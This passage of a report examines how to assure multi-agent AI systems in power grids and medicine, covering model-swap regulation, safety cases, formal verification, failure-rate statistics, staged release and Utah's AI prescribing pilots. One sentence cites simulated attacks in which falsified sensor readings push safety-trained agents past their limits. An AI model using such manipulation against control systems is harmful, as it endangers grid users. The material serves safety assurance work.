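A panel can become less accurate even when every model in it improves. In the earlier example, three agents are each right in 80% of cases and err independently, so their majority is right in 89.6%. If the suppliers replace all three models with ones that are each right in 85% of cases but all err on the same cases, the panel's accuracy falls to 85%. The manufacturer can detect this only by retesting the full panel. If each of the three suppliers replaces its model twice a year, on different dates, the manufacturer needs to run six full tests a year.

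In the United States, a change control plan might help, but it has to describe the planned changes, and a manufacturer can't say much about a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan to accept any future model that passes a fixed set of cases would give the FDA little idea of what it was approving. The safer arrangement is a contract that lets the manufacturer keep the old version until it has tested the new one. If the panel qualifies for the decision-support exemption, the FDA reviews neither the original panel nor the replacement, and the hospital may be the only organisation that checks them.

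In the EU, the exception for continued learning seems a poor fit for a model swap, because the supplier is replacing the model rather than letting the same system adapt automatically. A replacement that may affect compliance would probably need a new assessment. From August 2028, the manufacturer of a high-risk panel and its model supplier will also need a written agreement on the information, technical access and help the manufacturer requires. Breaches of this duty are punishable by fines, and suppliers of general-purpose models can't avoid the duty by releasing their models under an open-source licence. The Act does not specify how much notice a supplier must give before withdrawing a version, so the manufacturer would have to negotiate that.

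A hospital that assembles its own panel from general-purpose models may itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. According to the European Commission, a model supplier can't avoid those duties by excluding medical use in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote that use.

The gap between products also appears when a hospital connects the panel to other software, because each manufacturer can validate its own product while the hospital runs a combination that nobody has tested. For example, one company's triage tool might select which patients the panel receives, and a third company's tool might order tests based on the panel's diagnosis.

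### New rules or existing law

The case for relying on existing law is strong where one organisation controls the whole system. Transmission operators are already responsible for overloaded lines, and device manufacturers for wrong diagnoses. These duties concern results, so they don't become outdated when the technology changes. Writing detailed AI rules early is also risky. The EU had to postpone its main duties by 16 months for critical infrastructure and a year for regulated products, partly for lack of standards. Because almost no multi-agent system controls a live grid or treats patients yet, lawmakers would have to guess which failures matter.

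But rules that hold a party responsible for results work poorly when that party can't control the cause. A network company can't retrain its customers' inverters, and a penalty after a blackout does nothing to prevent it. The Iberian collapse shows that renewable plants could all follow Spain's fixed-ratio rule on reactive power and still have a harmful combined effect, even without AI.

ENTSO-E's remedy was to change how generators must respond to voltage, which connection rules govern. The same approach seems best for learning inverters. A connection agreement could require owners to declare learned policies, give notice before retraining, accept a common fallback, and supply a test version that the network company can run alongside other owners' versions. The network company could then check behaviour it is already responsible for. Manufacturers who object to handing over their policies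 could supply a sealed program that returns only actions, which would be enough for a joint simulation.

Hospitals have no equivalent of the network company. A health authority could require them to name someone responsible for each chain of connected diagnostic tools, with the power to block an update until the whole chain has passed a test. At a large hospital, this would add modestly to the work clinical safety staff already do. A small hospital may have nobody with the skills, and would need to share someone with neighbouring hospitals or buy the whole chain from a single supplier.

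## What evidence would justify trust

A network company that could run every owner's policies together would still have to decide which test results are good enough. The standard depends mostly on how much time people have to catch a mistake and how well anyone can test for it beforehand.

### How the cases differ

| Case | Time between decisions | Can a mistake be undone? | Testing before use | Owners | Can a person intervene in time? |
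|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning inverters | 3 minutes | At the next step, unless other plants have tripped | Good physics, poor wiring records | Households and several manufacturers | Not for each action |
| Transmission switching | 5 minutes | Partly, after a waiting period | Good for line loads, no protection settings | One or more operators | Sometimes |
| Control-room advice | 5 minutes to a day | Yes, until an operator acts | Same as for switching | Usually one operator | Yes |
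| COVID-19 restrictions | A day to a week | Only over weeks | Poor, because people change their behaviour | One government per region | Yes, but the harm appears late |
| Ventilator sharing | A day | After days in transit | Fair for stocks, weak for demand | Many hospitals or states | Yes |
| Jointly trained diagnostic model | One patient at a time | The model can go back a version, but a missed diagnosis may do lasting harm | Recorded patients | Up to dozens of hospitals | Yes |
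| Language-model panel | One patient at a time | Depends on the treatment | Recorded cases | One hospital, several model suppliers | Yes, if the clinician has an independent opinion |

Of the three applications, power grids have the best simulators but leave people the least time to intervene, so developers have to gather most of the evidence before the agents act, and equipment has to enforce the limits. A minister has days to reject a proposed regional restriction, but no simulator can reliably predict its effects, so a learned policy for restrictions should probably stay advisory, however well it scores in tests. Diagnosis is easier to check than either, because many patients' diseases eventually become clear and a hospital can compare them with the predictions.

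Who can show that a system is safe depends on how many owners it has. A single transmission operator can test its whole system, but when a feeder has inverters from two manufacturers, neither company can show that the combination is safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers start with one overall claim and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on something they can check, such as a test result. For example, "These inverters are safe" is too vague to check, so engineers might divide it into claims such as "Voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit on this feeder while these ten inverters run version 3."

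Researchers at the University of York have published two guides to writing safety cases for systems that learn or act autonomously. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with a single learned component in six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure in a model.
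3. Specify the data and check them.
4. Train the model and test it.
5. Verify the trained model against the requirements.
6. Install it in the full system and test again.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and a failure can send the developers back to an earlier stage. The first stage can change how much evidence is needed overall. For example, a cancer-screening model doesn't need to be as accurate if an independent clinician examines its output, and a learned controller needs less evidence behind it if conventional equipment backs it up.

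AMLAS mainly covers models that learn offline from labelled examples, so it suits a jointly trained X-ray model better than a group of grid agents. It also covers only the component. The second guide, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026), covers the whole system in eight stages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

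SACE requires developers to define the conditions in which the system may operate autonomously, and then to show that it also stays safe outside them. The system must detect when it leaves those conditions and have a low-risk way to behave when it does. For example, if a utility switches a street to another feeder, the inverters on that street are outside their defined conditions, even though the inverters themselves have not changed.

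SACE focuses on a single autonomous system and does not explicitly address several systems that collaborate. It covers only work done before deployment, and it applies only once someone else has defined "sufficiently safe". Version 1.1, published in July 2026, kept these limits.

### An extension to reinforcement learning

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to agents that learn by trial and reward. These agents have no fixed dataset to check, so the third stage instead produces plans for training, the developers' own tests, and verification by a separate team. The developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the agent to pass it.

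The method was demonstrated on a single simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of trips. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and spent an average of about 16 steps in the zones. The verification team got similar results in 500 random trials. When the team ran 250 more trials that started close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

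The random trials were weaker evidence than they looked. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 58%, which is below the requirement. The 20-step limit also applied to every trip, but the tests reported only an average. A power-grid version would also need tests of specific difficult conditions, such as a sunny holiday with low demand, and a count of every violation.

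Retraining can also invalidate a safety case, because the case describes one version of a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking the case's claims to live measurements. If a claim assumes that voltage forecasts are accurate to within 0.005 per unit and the measured error reaches 0.01, the operator knows which part of the argument no longer holds.

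### A sketch for learning inverters

Suppose a network company wants to allow ten learning inverters on one feeder. The main hazard is overshoot when several inverters correct the same voltage rise at once. Voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit at every point on the feeder and at every step.

To enforce the limit, the company could let each policy make only small adjustments to conventional droop control. Suppose measurements show that droop control alone keeps the feeder between 0.97 and 1.03. A fixed program in each inverter restricts its policy to adjustments that change the voltage by at most 0.0015 anywhere on the feeder. Even if all ten policies make their worst permitted choice together, the voltage moves by only 0.015 and stays between 0.955 and 1.045. It stays in that range whatever the policies have learned, and the inverters don't need to communicate to keep it there.

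The evidence then has to support the numbers in that calculation more than the policies. The company would measure how strongly each inverter affects the voltage, test the fixed program on real hardware, and simulate the feeder with every policy at its worst. It would also have to check that the inverters do not cause oscillations by reacting to one another, because adding up their separate effects would not show this.

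The worst case stays within the limit only if the inverters are at most a third more effective than measured and the feeder has no more than thirteen of them. The company therefore needs to know when a customer installs another learning inverter or when engineers rewire the street. In either case, all the inverters should return to droop control until someone repeats the calculation. The narrow range also reduces what learning can gain, and if the policies save hardly any energy within it, the company has little reason to use them.

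### What formal verification can prove

Tests check a controller in particular situations, while formal verification is meant to prove that it behaves acceptably in every situation within a stated range. Many verifiers calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each part of a neural network can produce.

Suppose a very small controller receives a voltage v between 1.00 and 1.06 and absorbs this much reactive power:

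max(0, 5(v − 1.00)) − max(0, 5(v − 1.04))

The first term lies between 0 and 0.30 and the second between 0 and 0.10. If the verifier treats them separately, it can prove only that the controller absorbs at most 0.30 units, although the true maximum is 0.20. If the safe maximum is 0.25, this proof fails even though the controller is safe. The verifier can then divide the range into 1.00 to 1.04, 1.04 to 1.05 and 1.05 to 1.06. The upper bounds become 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25, so the proof succeeds.

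Dividing input ranges takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Splitting the range of voltage readings for each of 38 inverters into three parts would give about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Better verifiers avoid much of this work. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that uses tighter bounds and scales much better than general-purpose solvers. The verifier can certify that a learned controller keeps a modelled system stable and within its limits, and it can help train controllers that are easier to verify.

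Verification still works only for systems of modest size. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that exact verification is hard to extend to deep networks and systems with many variables. For power grids, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) says exact methods are typically limited to moderately sized networks and linear constraints, whereas real power flows are non-linear. Verification can still be useful when a controller sometimes breaks a limit, because it can prove how large the worst violation could be.

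*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses rigorous proofs for small power systems and sampled checks for medium-sized ones, because the computing burden grows with size. It argues that enough successes of both kinds make a guarantee for medium-sized systems "almost assured", which is weaker than a proof. There is no fixed number of buses beyond which proof becomes impractical, since the difficulty also depends on the neural network and the property to prove. But a proof for a large grid with many interacting learned policies looks infeasible for now. Jin also lists scaling to large power systems among the field's remaining challenges.

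A proof also applies only to the grid model and policy version it was based on. Rival manufacturers would have to give the verifier their policies, and every retraining would require a new proof. For now, it makes more sense to verify the small fixed program that restricts the inverters than the policies themselves.

### How much failure-free operation is enough

Experience can supply some of the missing evidence, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose a system has run n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

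(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be about 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing all 100.

An agent that acts every five minutes makes 1,051,200 decisions in ten years. To support a claim of fewer than one unsafe action in that time, an operator needs about three times as many decisions without an unsafe action, or 3.15 million. At one site, that takes 30 years. One unsafe action during the test would raise that to about 47 years.

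Decisions made five minutes apart are not independent, so a hot afternoon is closer to one trial than to sixty. Counting each day as one trial gives the same 30 years but supports a weaker claim, that there is fewer than one bad day in ten years, and a bad day could contain dozens of unsafe actions. An agent that acted every minute would make five times as many decisions without building the case any faster, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many different conditions the agent has operated in.

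An operator also cannot count the decisions of each agent on a feeder as separate trials, because the voltage depends on all the agents at once. Thirty-eight inverters would together make 3.15 million decisions in 288 days, but each step counts as only one trial of the whole group.

Pooling records from 30 sites could provide 30 years of experience in one year, but the sites may fail together. They have to run the same policy, because a clean record for one policy is poor evidence about another. They therefore share the policy's flaws, and often the conditions that expose them. If the policy fails in a kind of heatwave that comes once in ten years, all 30 sites may get through a mild year without failing, then fail on the same afternoon in a later year. If the sites also affect one another's voltages or line loads, a mistake at one can cause failures at others.

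A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If results at any two of m sites have a correlation of ρ (rho), the sites are worth this many independent ones:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty sites with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much evidence as 4.4 independent sites, so a year of operation at all 30 counts as 4.4 years of independent evidence rather than 30. Each added site helps less than the one before, and at this correlation even a million sites would provide only as much evidence as five independent ones.

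A simulator can easily run 3.15 million decisions, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated grid. If the simulator omits a protection setting, none of those decisions will test its effects.

A separate layer of protection reduces the evidence needed by much more. Suppose a protective device stops 99% of unsafe actions. To keep the total below one unsafe action in ten years, the policy must propose fewer than 100 in that time. Supporting that claim takes about 110 days without an unsafe proposal, instead of 30 years. A full year would be better because it includes every season. The 99% figure needs evidence too, but engineers can test the device by deliberately creating dangerous situations. If it stops 300 unsafe actions out of 300, its miss rate is below about 1%.

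The calculation works only if the device and the policy fail in different situations. A runtime shield that relies on the same incorrect grid model as the policy may approve the actions that the policy gets wrong.

### Tests that need several agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can pass their individual evaluations and still fail as a group, often only after many rounds of interaction. It recommends running all the agents together in a controlled environment, configured as they will be in use. Groups need four kinds of test that would be pointless for a single agent.

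Engineers should test the agents with communication cut completely and with it cut in part. A partial loss can be worse, because some agents keep following an agreed plan that others no longer have. The test should also include delayed messages. If a neighbour's voltage reading of 1.06 arrives ten minutes late, an agent may try to lower a voltage that has already fallen.

Tests should include cases where one agent fails, freezes or acts on old settings, much as N−1 tests of a power grid remove one line at a time. For 38 inverters, a simulator can cover all 38 single failures and all 703 possible pairs. Replacing an agent needs a separate test, because during a software update half the fleet may run the old version and half the new one for a week, a combination nobody trained. A diagnostic panel likewise needs a new test when a supplier replaces one of its models.

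The hardest case is when all the agents make the same mistake. Waiting for this to happen by chance would take too long, so engineers can force every agent to take its most harmful permitted action at once. If the system stays within its limits, it no longer matters much whether the agents' policies are correlated. A panel of language models has no such worst action, so a hospital can instead collect cases on which the models previously agreed on a wrong diagnosis and check whether the panel now passes those cases to a doctor.

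Finally, the return to conventional control has to work when conditions are already bad, since that is when the agents will need it. If ten inverters all switch to droop control in the same second, the sudden change may itself disturb the voltage. If they all return to their learned policies once the voltage looks normal, the problem may recur. Engineers should test a staggered return, and also a feeder where only half the inverters have fallen back.

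In simulated tests, Zhu, Jiang and Kong found that falsified sensor readings can push agents trained for safety past their limits (*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Release in stages

No single test is enough to justify trust, so developers can give a system more freedom in stages as the evidence grows. The table suggests conditions for starting and stopping each stage. A system that meets a stopping condition goes back at least one stage.

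| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The developers have written down the hazards, the limits and a conventional method to beat | The agents break a limit in a targeted test, or do no better than the conventional method |
| Recorded data | A separate team has tested the full group of agents | Any site or patient group falls below its minimum standard |
| Shadow mode | Live data arrive in the form and at the speed the agents expect | The agents' combined proposals would break a limit, or they meet conditions that their training left out |
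| Advice | Shadow mode has covered every season, or enough patients with confirmed diagnoses | Staff accept deliberately bad advice in exercises, or ignore most warnings |
| Bounded action | The worst permitted joint action is safe, the fallback works, and a named person has approved in writing | The system breaks a limit, or anyone changes a policy or the network |

Recorded data can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as missing readings and faulty meters. But the records contain only the consequences of past actions, so they are better for testing predictions than decisions.

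Shadow mode has a similar weakness, which is worse with several agents. Suppose droop control is holding a feeder at 1.04, and four agents in shadow mode each propose to lower the voltage by 0.03. Together the proposals would lower it to 0.92, but nobody would see this without simulating their combined effect. At the next step the real feeder is still at 1.04, so the trial never shows how the agents would react to 0.92. The problem is much smaller for a diagnostic model, because a prediction that nobody acts on does not change the patient's disease.

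The advice stage tests the operators as well as the software, including whether the operators notice bad advice, which the GridOptions trial did not cover. A company could include 60 wrong recommendations in simulator exercises. If the operators rejected all 60, their rate of missing such errors in exercises would be below about 5%, though they may be less careful at the end of a night shift.

Bounded action should start small, for instance on one feeder, within the narrow range described above, and with an engineer on duty. The company can widen the range later, but each change alters the worst case, so the company must recalculate it each time.

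### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah provides an example of staged release. In the autumn of 2026, the state allowed the New York company Nolla Health to let a single AI system, rather than a group of agents, issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults without severe acne and can choose only from approved topical treatments.

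ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the program's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a person. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ABC News reports that the second-stage reviews take place at least weekly, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports that they take place daily.

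Even a perfect record would be weaker evidence than these safeguards might suggest. With no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. With none in 500, it could be about 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. The pilot's 95% target also allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, and the true disagreement rate could then be about 10%.

The requirement of no serious adverse events is easy to meet because acne creams seldom cause any. Even if the system caused one serious adverse event per 1,000 patients, it would have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without one. This is acceptable mainly because the possible harm is small. The same numbers would be poor evidence for a system that prescribes heart medicine.

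Another Utah pilot, for renewing psychiatric medication, has stricter targets. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. It must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

A pilot's stop criterion is also more convincing when people know in advance who will apply it and which result will trigger it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. The board is only advisory, but the state's AI office can change or cancel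 the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the acne pilot to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal. The company cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and the state does not endorse the technology. These are sensible terms that a grid regulator could copy, but the pilot's statistics would be harder to apply to a grid. One patient's prescription does not affect another patient's outcome, so 500 patients come close to 500 independent trials. Because inverters on connected feeders can affect one another, 500 of them might amount to only a few independent trials.

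### Would this block safer systems?

Demanding all this evidence delays systems that could prevent harm. Conventional control failed in the Iberian blackout, doctors make mistakes, and some patients have no doctor nearby. If a learned system is already better than current practice, each further year of testing allows harm that the system could have prevented. Utilities started using droop control without anyone first requiring 30 years of operation without failures.

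This objection is right about frequent failures. AMLAS allows developers to set the acceptable risk by comparison with an existing system, and such comparisons can be quick. Suppose the voltage leaves the band in 1% of steps under droop control and 0.5% under learned control. About 4,700 independent steps under each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes per step, that is about 16 days each, or a few months if neighbouring steps are similar. A network company could alternate the two methods daily so that both are tested in similar weather. A learned system that performs better in such a comparison, and whose worst permitted action is harmless, should not have to wait decades.

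The objection is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose 100 feeders under droop control each spend ten hours a year outside the voltage band, at different times. Under a shared learned policy, each spends only five hours outside it, but all 100 do so on the same afternoon. The average has halved, yet the new system could trip generators across a whole region. A trial of a few months would probably record only the improvement. The comparison therefore has to include the worst day as well as the average one. Conventional control has an advantage on the worst day because engineers have decades of records of how it fails and can work out what a fixed rule will do in conditions where it has never been used.

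The amount of evidence required should depend on the worst the agents could do. Ten inverters that can move the voltage by only 0.015 need a correct calculation, a tested fallback and perhaps a year of monitoring. If the same policies could use the inverters' full capacity on every feeder in a region, a year without failures would still be compatible with an average of about three failures a year, one of which might be a blackout.
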